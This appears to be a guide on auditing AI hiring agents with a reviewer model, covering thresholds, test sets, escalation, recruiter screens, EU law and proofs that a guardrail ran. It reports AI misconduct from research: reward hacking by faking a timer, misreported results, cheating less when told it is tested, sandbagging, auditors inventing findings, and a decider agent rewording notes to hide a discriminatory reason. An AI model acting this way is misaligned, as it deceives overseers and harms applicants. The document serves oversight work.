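| 4 or more | 90% | 15% | 1,575 | 394 | $15,750 | $4,000 | $19,750 |

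A threshold of 7 is the cheapest of the three. Lowering it to 4 would catch 10 more faults, saving $4,000, but the recruiters would have to read 1,000 more files at a cost of $10,000. If 10% of decisions were faulty, a threshold of 4 would be the cheapest, because many more of the extra flags would be right.

Suppose the recruiters have only 100 hours a month, enough to read 400 files. They could read all 159 files that score 9 or 10 and a random 241 of the 416 that score 7 or 8. They would catch about 72 faults instead of 80. Reading the rest would take another 44 hours, which would cost $1,750 and prevent about $3,400 of losses, so in this example the company should pay for the extra hours rather than raise the threshold.

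The result depends heavily on the $400. Most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. Each check should also have its own threshold, because some alarms take longer to review than others. A recruiter can confirm a contradiction between two dates in a minute or two but might need an hour to investigate a possible case of discrimination.

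The budget also assumes that recruiters recognise real faults when they are flagged. If they dismiss a quarter of the correct flags as false alarms, the effective catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes this problem in the training of AI models. Automated checks and reviews flagged more than 10% of a set of training environments, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use.

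Even someone who knows the subject can misjudge a flag after a quick look. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), LessWrong user peralice describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and suspecting the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model, Claude Fable 5.2, had misreported the numbers in its own code. A recruiter should therefore check the original documents, not just the worker agents' account, before the company counts a flag as a false alarm.

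### Planting faults

To fill in a table like the one above, the company needs labelled cases. If 1% of decisions are faulty, an audit of 2,000 would yield only about 20 faulty ones, so the company will have to plant most of the faults in its test set.

Sound cases are easier to find, but measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many of them. If the reviewer flags 10 of 200 sound decisions, the true rate could be between about 3% and 9%, or 270 to 890 false alarms a month. With 2,000 sound cases, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

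People also have to check that these cases are sound. METR expects about 6% of the transcripts it presumed harmless without reviewing them by hand to be mislabeled. If 6% of the company's "sound" cases were faulty and the reviewer flagged 80% of those, a true false-alarm rate of 5% would appear to be 9.5%. METR avoided this by testing its monitors only on transcripts people had reviewed.

Planted faults can make a reviewer look better than it is, most simply by being too obvious. For example, anyone can spot that a reader's figure has changed from six years to 60. METR notes that its planted examples are often too obvious, and that real sandbagging might look exactly like the work of a weaker model. The company should plant faults of the same size and type as those its audits have found, such as a missed part-time job.

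Planting cases may also leave signs that the reviewer can detect. METR used the same procedure to edit the reasoning in all runs, including harmless ones, so that the editing could not reveal which cases were planted. In the hiring example, the company should likewise save changed and unchanged files the same way, with the same formatting and plausible timestamps.

Test files with only one planted fault can also create false confidence. In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark, the best models' detection rate rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months, but the 99% is for papers with one error each. Models found a smaller share of the errors in papers with more than one. A reviewer might similarly find a wrong date, stop looking, and miss the false reason in the decider's note, so some test files should contain two or three faults.

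If the company instead feeds invented applicants through the whole pipeline and waits for the agents to make mistakes, the agents may behave differently because the cases look like tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily staged transcripts could be told from real ones. Giving the auditing model real system prompts, tools and code raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. Using real job adverts and résumés should likewise make the invented applications more realistic.

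Tuning the reviewer on planted faults can also teach it to report faults that aren't there. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models that had hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. With their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then rewarded it for producing the better of two investigations, but still had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. In their best version, these made up half of each training batch. A company could cause the same problem by rewriting the reviewer's prompt until it catches every planted fault. The company should also test each new prompt on sound files, and keep some files back for a final test.

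### Sampling the decisions that the reviewer passed

Recruiters who read only flagged files never see what the reviewer misses. METR used other means to find a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag. In one run in MALT, an agent had altered the clock so that its program would seem to run 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

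The company should therefore have recruiters check a random sample of passed decisions every month, including those with a score of 0. Even if recruiters check 300 passed files and find no faults, up to about 1% of all passed decisions could still be faulty. That would be 94 missed faults a month, and if the reviewer had caught 80, its catch rate could be as low as 46%. Combining the samples over a year gives a better estimate, provided that the agents haven't changed. Complaints from applicants can also reveal missed faults, but they can't be used to estimate the catch rate because many people never complain.

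### Separate results for each check and language

A reviewer can have a high overall catch rate and still miss most faults of one type. Suppose a test set has 100 faults, and the reviewer catches 66 of 70 contradictions, 12 of 20 unfaithful explanations and 2 of 10 cases of unfair treatment. Its overall catch rate is 80%, but its rate for unfair treatment is only 20%. The company should report the three rates separately and add more of the rarer faults to the test set, since ten cases are too few for a useful estimate.

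Results can also vary with the language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a project that used 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum, in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored models' answers, and the team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into guardrail policies written in English and Farsi. The guardrails gave different scores depending on the policy's language, even though the content was identical. Guardrails that worked from text alone often passed answers they could not verify, such as a claim that a certain aid organisation exists.

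The team then let 35 people compare judges with and without tools such as web search. The two kinds of judge reached the same verdict 90% of the time. Agreement doesn't show that either was right. One judge, GPT-5 Nano, also rarely used its tools, averaging 0.2 calls per run compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed.

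If the hiring company receives résumés in several languages, it should have native speakers translate a set of test files and compare the reviewer's results across languages. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% for English résumés and 15% for Farsi ones. Sound decisions about the Farsi-speaking applicants would then be three times as likely to be held for a recruiter to check. A separate threshold for each language could equalize the false-alarm rates, but if the reviewer is worse at reading Farsi, it would miss more faults in the Farsi files. In that case, the company would need a better reviewer or more human checks for Farsi.

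### Retesting after a model change

A new worker model can change both the fault rate and how much that rate shifts when the model is told it is being tested. The LessWrong experiment added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They still suggest that a base rate from staged tests could be far too low for one version of a model and roughly right for the version before it.

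A new reviewer model changes what the scores mean. GPT-5 and o4-mini spread their scores differently in METR's test, so a threshold of 7 that suits one model may flag far too much or too little with another. Before it switches, the company should run the old and new reviewers on the same labelled files, choose the threshold again and check for refusals.

The company should repeat the test when it changes a prompt, and run about 100 fixed files every week in case a vendor updates a model without notice. If the reviewer usually flags 40 of these files and suddenly flags 25, someone should find out why before relying on its scores again. The company also needs to add new cases from recent audits, because old files won't contain the kinds of mistakes that a new scorer makes.

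## What to do when the reviewer raises a flag

When a decision's score reaches the alarm threshold, the company can respond in four ways. It can block the output, so that no letter goes out. It can return the work to a worker agent for revision. It can escalate the file to a recruiter, who makes the decision. Or it can record the flag and send the letter anyway.

Blocking a letter is rarely enough, because the applicant still has no answer. In practice, the company holds the letter while an agent or a recruiter deals with the problem. Recording the fault is enough if it can't affect the result, as with a misspelled job title.

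| Fault | First response | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's figure contradicts the résumé | Hold the letter and return the file to the reader | A new reading, then a new rating and verdict |
| The résumé and cover letter contradict each other | Hold and escalate | An answer from the applicant |
| The note hides the real reason | Hold and escalate | A ruling on whether that reason may count, then a new decision |
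| A matched pair gets different verdicts every time | Hold and escalate | A change to the agent responsible, then a rerun of everyone it rated |
| Invitation rates differ between groups | Record, and alert whoever runs the pipeline | The same, once somebody has found the cause |

Changing one decision can't correct a gap between groups. If the decider has invited 150 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women, inviting one more woman raises the women's rate from 25% to 25.2%. Closing the gap would take 25 more invitations, and the company would be choosing those 25 people by their sex. The company should look for the cause instead. If the scorer takes off points for career gaps and the company decides this is wrong, it has to correct the scorer and rerun all 1,000 applications, including the men's. Until then, it should pause rejections, because each new one could repeat the fault.

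Recruiters' time is limited, so the company should escalate only what a person can settle better than a program. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) makes a similar point about security, where companies will soon have thousands of agents and human approval isn't always the best safeguard.

### How revision can hide a fault

Suppose an applicant has six years of payroll experience and a two-year career gap. The scorer gives her a low rating because of the gap, and the decider rejects her with the note "under five years of experience". The reviewer objects that she has six. The decider then changes the note to "other candidates were a better match". Nothing in the file contradicts this, so the reviewer passes it. She is still rejected because of the gap, but the new note makes the fault harder to find.

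Repeated attempts also give a faulty output more chances to get through. Suppose the reviewer catches a faulty output 80% of the time, and the decider only rewords it after each objection. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the output gets through within three reviews is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for a single review. The actual chance could be lower, because a reviewer that notices a fault once will probably notice it again. It could also be higher, because the decider learns from each objection what to avoid.

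The company should therefore redo the step that went wrong, not the explanation. If the reader missed a job, it should read the résumé again, and the scorer and decider should then start over with the corrected figure. Telling the reader which page to look at is safe because anyone can check the new figure against the résumé.

A hidden reason needs different handling, because the decider can satisfy the objection just by rewording its explanation. If the hidden reason is a career gap, a recruiter should first decide whether the gap should be allowed to count. If so, the note has to mention it. If not, the company should remove the gap from the scorer's input and run the case again.

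A few rules keep the loop from going on too long:

1. Allow one revision for a factual error, and send the file to a recruiter if the second review fails.
2. Escalate immediately if the verdict stays the same but the reason for it changes.
3. Don't use revision for suspected discrimination.
4. Never release a letter just because the agents have run out of attempts or time.
5. Count the original fault in the statistics even if the revision passes. Otherwise the worker agents will look more reliable than they are.

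The second review needs a new session, without the first objection or the worker's reply. A reviewer that sees them may check only whether the worker answered the objection. It should recheck these facts from the original sources:

- every figure the reader took from the résumé, including those that nobody disputed, since a new reading can introduce new errors
- the job rule that applied on the date of the decision
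- whether the new rating and verdict used the corrected figure or are left over from the first run
- for a hidden reason, whether changing that factor still changes the result

*The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026), an exercise O'Reilly published on 30 November, divided the work similarly. One agent analysed a common claim about football, and a second checked the evidence, numbers, wording and limits of the conclusion, with clear rules for revision. The checker caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even though the counts were right.

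The same can happen in hiring. If 38 of the 40 people invited have no career gap, a scorer might write that "candidates without gaps are stronger". The count is correct, but it shows only who the decider chose. A reviewer that checked only the numbers would pass the sentence. One exercise can't show how often a checker catches such errors, but it does give a good reason to check the wording as well as the arithmetic.

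### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Escalation works only if the recruiter notices when an agent is wrong. Experiments disagree about whether explanations help with this.

The best result for explanations comes from the experiment with law-school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. All participants saw the AI's answer, and some also saw its probabilities or an explanation.

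| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right AI answers | Overcame wrong AI answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers therefore did worse than if they had accepted all of them, while people with the model's explanations did better. The reported statistics suggest that each condition had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall difference between conditions is too large to be due to chance.

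Other experiments found that explanations mostly make people agree more with predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not clearly improve people's average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made people slower.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a test closer to a recruiter's job. People checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations were faster to use than the full article. People with the paragraphs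 judged the answers about as well as people with the article, but people with explanations missed more errors. There was some evidence that this problem was worse for complex answers.

The model in this study was instructed to justify the answer, much as in the bad reviewer prompt described earlier, but it still pointed out the error in some wrong answers. A neutral prompt might have helped people more, so the study is mainly evidence against one-sided justifications. The wrong answers were also made up for the study, because the AI's real answers had all been correct.

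The results most likely differ because only the readers of the law-school questions could check the explanations. A law-school question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. In the animal study, people who got explanations did not get the article that contained the proof. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely make people and AI together better than either alone, because they don't help people verify the answer.

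Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

### What to show the recruiter

The recruiter should therefore see the evidence itself. A link isn't enough, because few people open one, according to studies cited in *Show me the evidence* (2026). For an applicant whose second job the reader missed, the screen could look like this:

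| Item | Text on the recruiter's screen |
|---|---|
| On hold | Rejection; the job requires five years of payroll work |
| Evidence | Résumé, page 1: "Payroll clerk, March 2017 to March 2021". Page 2: "Payroll assistant, March 2021 to March 2023" |
| Disputed step | The reader recorded four years and left out the job on page 2 |
| Strongest case against the rejection | The two jobs add up to six years |
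| Strongest case for it | The rule may not count work as an assistant |

The recruiter can use the disputed step to decide where to look. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites evidence that highlighting inconsistencies in an AI's output can reduce over-reliance, which gives some support for pointing out conflicts like this.

The decider's note already argues for the rejection, so the recruiter also needs the case against it. The recruiter should see both sides because a one-sided objection could persuade recruiters to overturn sound decisions. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, six out of seven flags were false alarms. For the same reason, the screen should hide the suspicion score and any verdict from the reviewer until the recruiter has decided.

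Recruiters who write down their own view before they see anything from the AI may still misjudge when to rely on it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites studies in which measures that force people to think first reduced over-reliance but did not make their reliance more appropriate. People can become more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones. The company should test its screen on files with known answers and count both the faults recruiters miss and the sound decisions they overturn.

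### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies when:

- an organisation makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree
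- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes hiring systems. The "deployer", the company that uses the system, must provide the explanations, so an employer can't leave this to the vendor of its scorer.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley confirms that employment systems fall under Annex III and lists their original date as 2 August 2026.

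Under *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The new regulation delays only the sections that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. It doesn't postpone Article 86 by name, but Article 86 depends on that classification, so the most plausible reading is that applicants can't use it against a hiring system until December 2027.

The Act also makes an exception for older systems. If a company starts using a system before the new date, the rules for high-risk systems apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Replacing the model behind a scorer might count as a significant change, so a private employer shouldn't rely on the exception for long.

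The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but mainly those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a recruiter bases on an AI's rating, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

In the leading case, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that people in her position must get a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which of their personal data the system used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information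 to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Can an unfaithful explanation meet the duty?

If a career gap led to a rejection, a note about experience can't serve as the explanation under the GDPR, however clear it is, because it doesn't describe the principles actually applied. In a credit case with a similar problem, Dun & Bradstreet gave a customer a result that differed from her actual profile. According to Mondaq, the court held that the company must explain how it reached the actual profile.

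The answer is probably the same under Article 86, since an explanation that leaves out the career gap leaves out a main element of the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the court's reasoning also applies to the AI Act. It bases this partly on the two laws using the same wording, but the wording differs slightly. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", while Article 86 requires meaningful explanations of the decision. Its stronger argument is that the right is meant to help people challenge decisions, which they can't do effectively if they have been given the wrong reason.

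Neither law requires a company to explain every calculation inside a neural network. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, and reruns provide this. In the earlier example, removing the career gap raised the number of invitations from 1 in 10 runs to 9. The company could write:

> You have six years of payroll experience, which meets our minimum. Our system gave weight to the gap between your jobs. In our tests, it usually invited you when we removed the gap.

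A model can draft the letter to the applicant, but the claims have to come from the trace and the reruns. A specific letter makes it easier for the applicant to complain, which gives companies a reason to prefer a vague one. A reviewer that checks only whether letters are clear and polite would let vague letters through.

### How an outsider can check that a guardrail ran

An applicant, a regulator or a vendor's client may want proof that the promised reviewer ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get this proof without seeing the company's private agent. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware can certify which program is running there.

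1. The developer publishes the guardrail's code and loads it into the protected area. The hardware records a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer loads the private agent. All its inputs and outputs have to pass through the public program.
3. For each response, the hardware signs a document with the program's hash and another hash of the input and response.
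4. The outsider checks the signature, calculates both hashes independently and compares them with the document.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. The check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to the signed document or the response. Running in the protected area made the guardrails and the agents 25% to 38% slower. The paper reports an average of 34%, although its four figures average 30%. Signing took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of an ordinary small server, but affordable for most employers.

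The proof doesn't show that the guardrail's verdict was right. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and each miss could have carried a valid proof. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it. Outsiders still have to trust the cloud provider and any outside model that the guardrail calls. A flaw in the public program could also let the agent bypass the guardrail.

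In hiring, a vendor could run the same applicant through the system several times and show only the version that passed, with a genuine proof. The proof also doesn't cover what people do afterwards, such as a recruiter dismissing a correct flag. An auditor would therefore need the full record of attempts and overrides, and the reviewer's measured catch rate.
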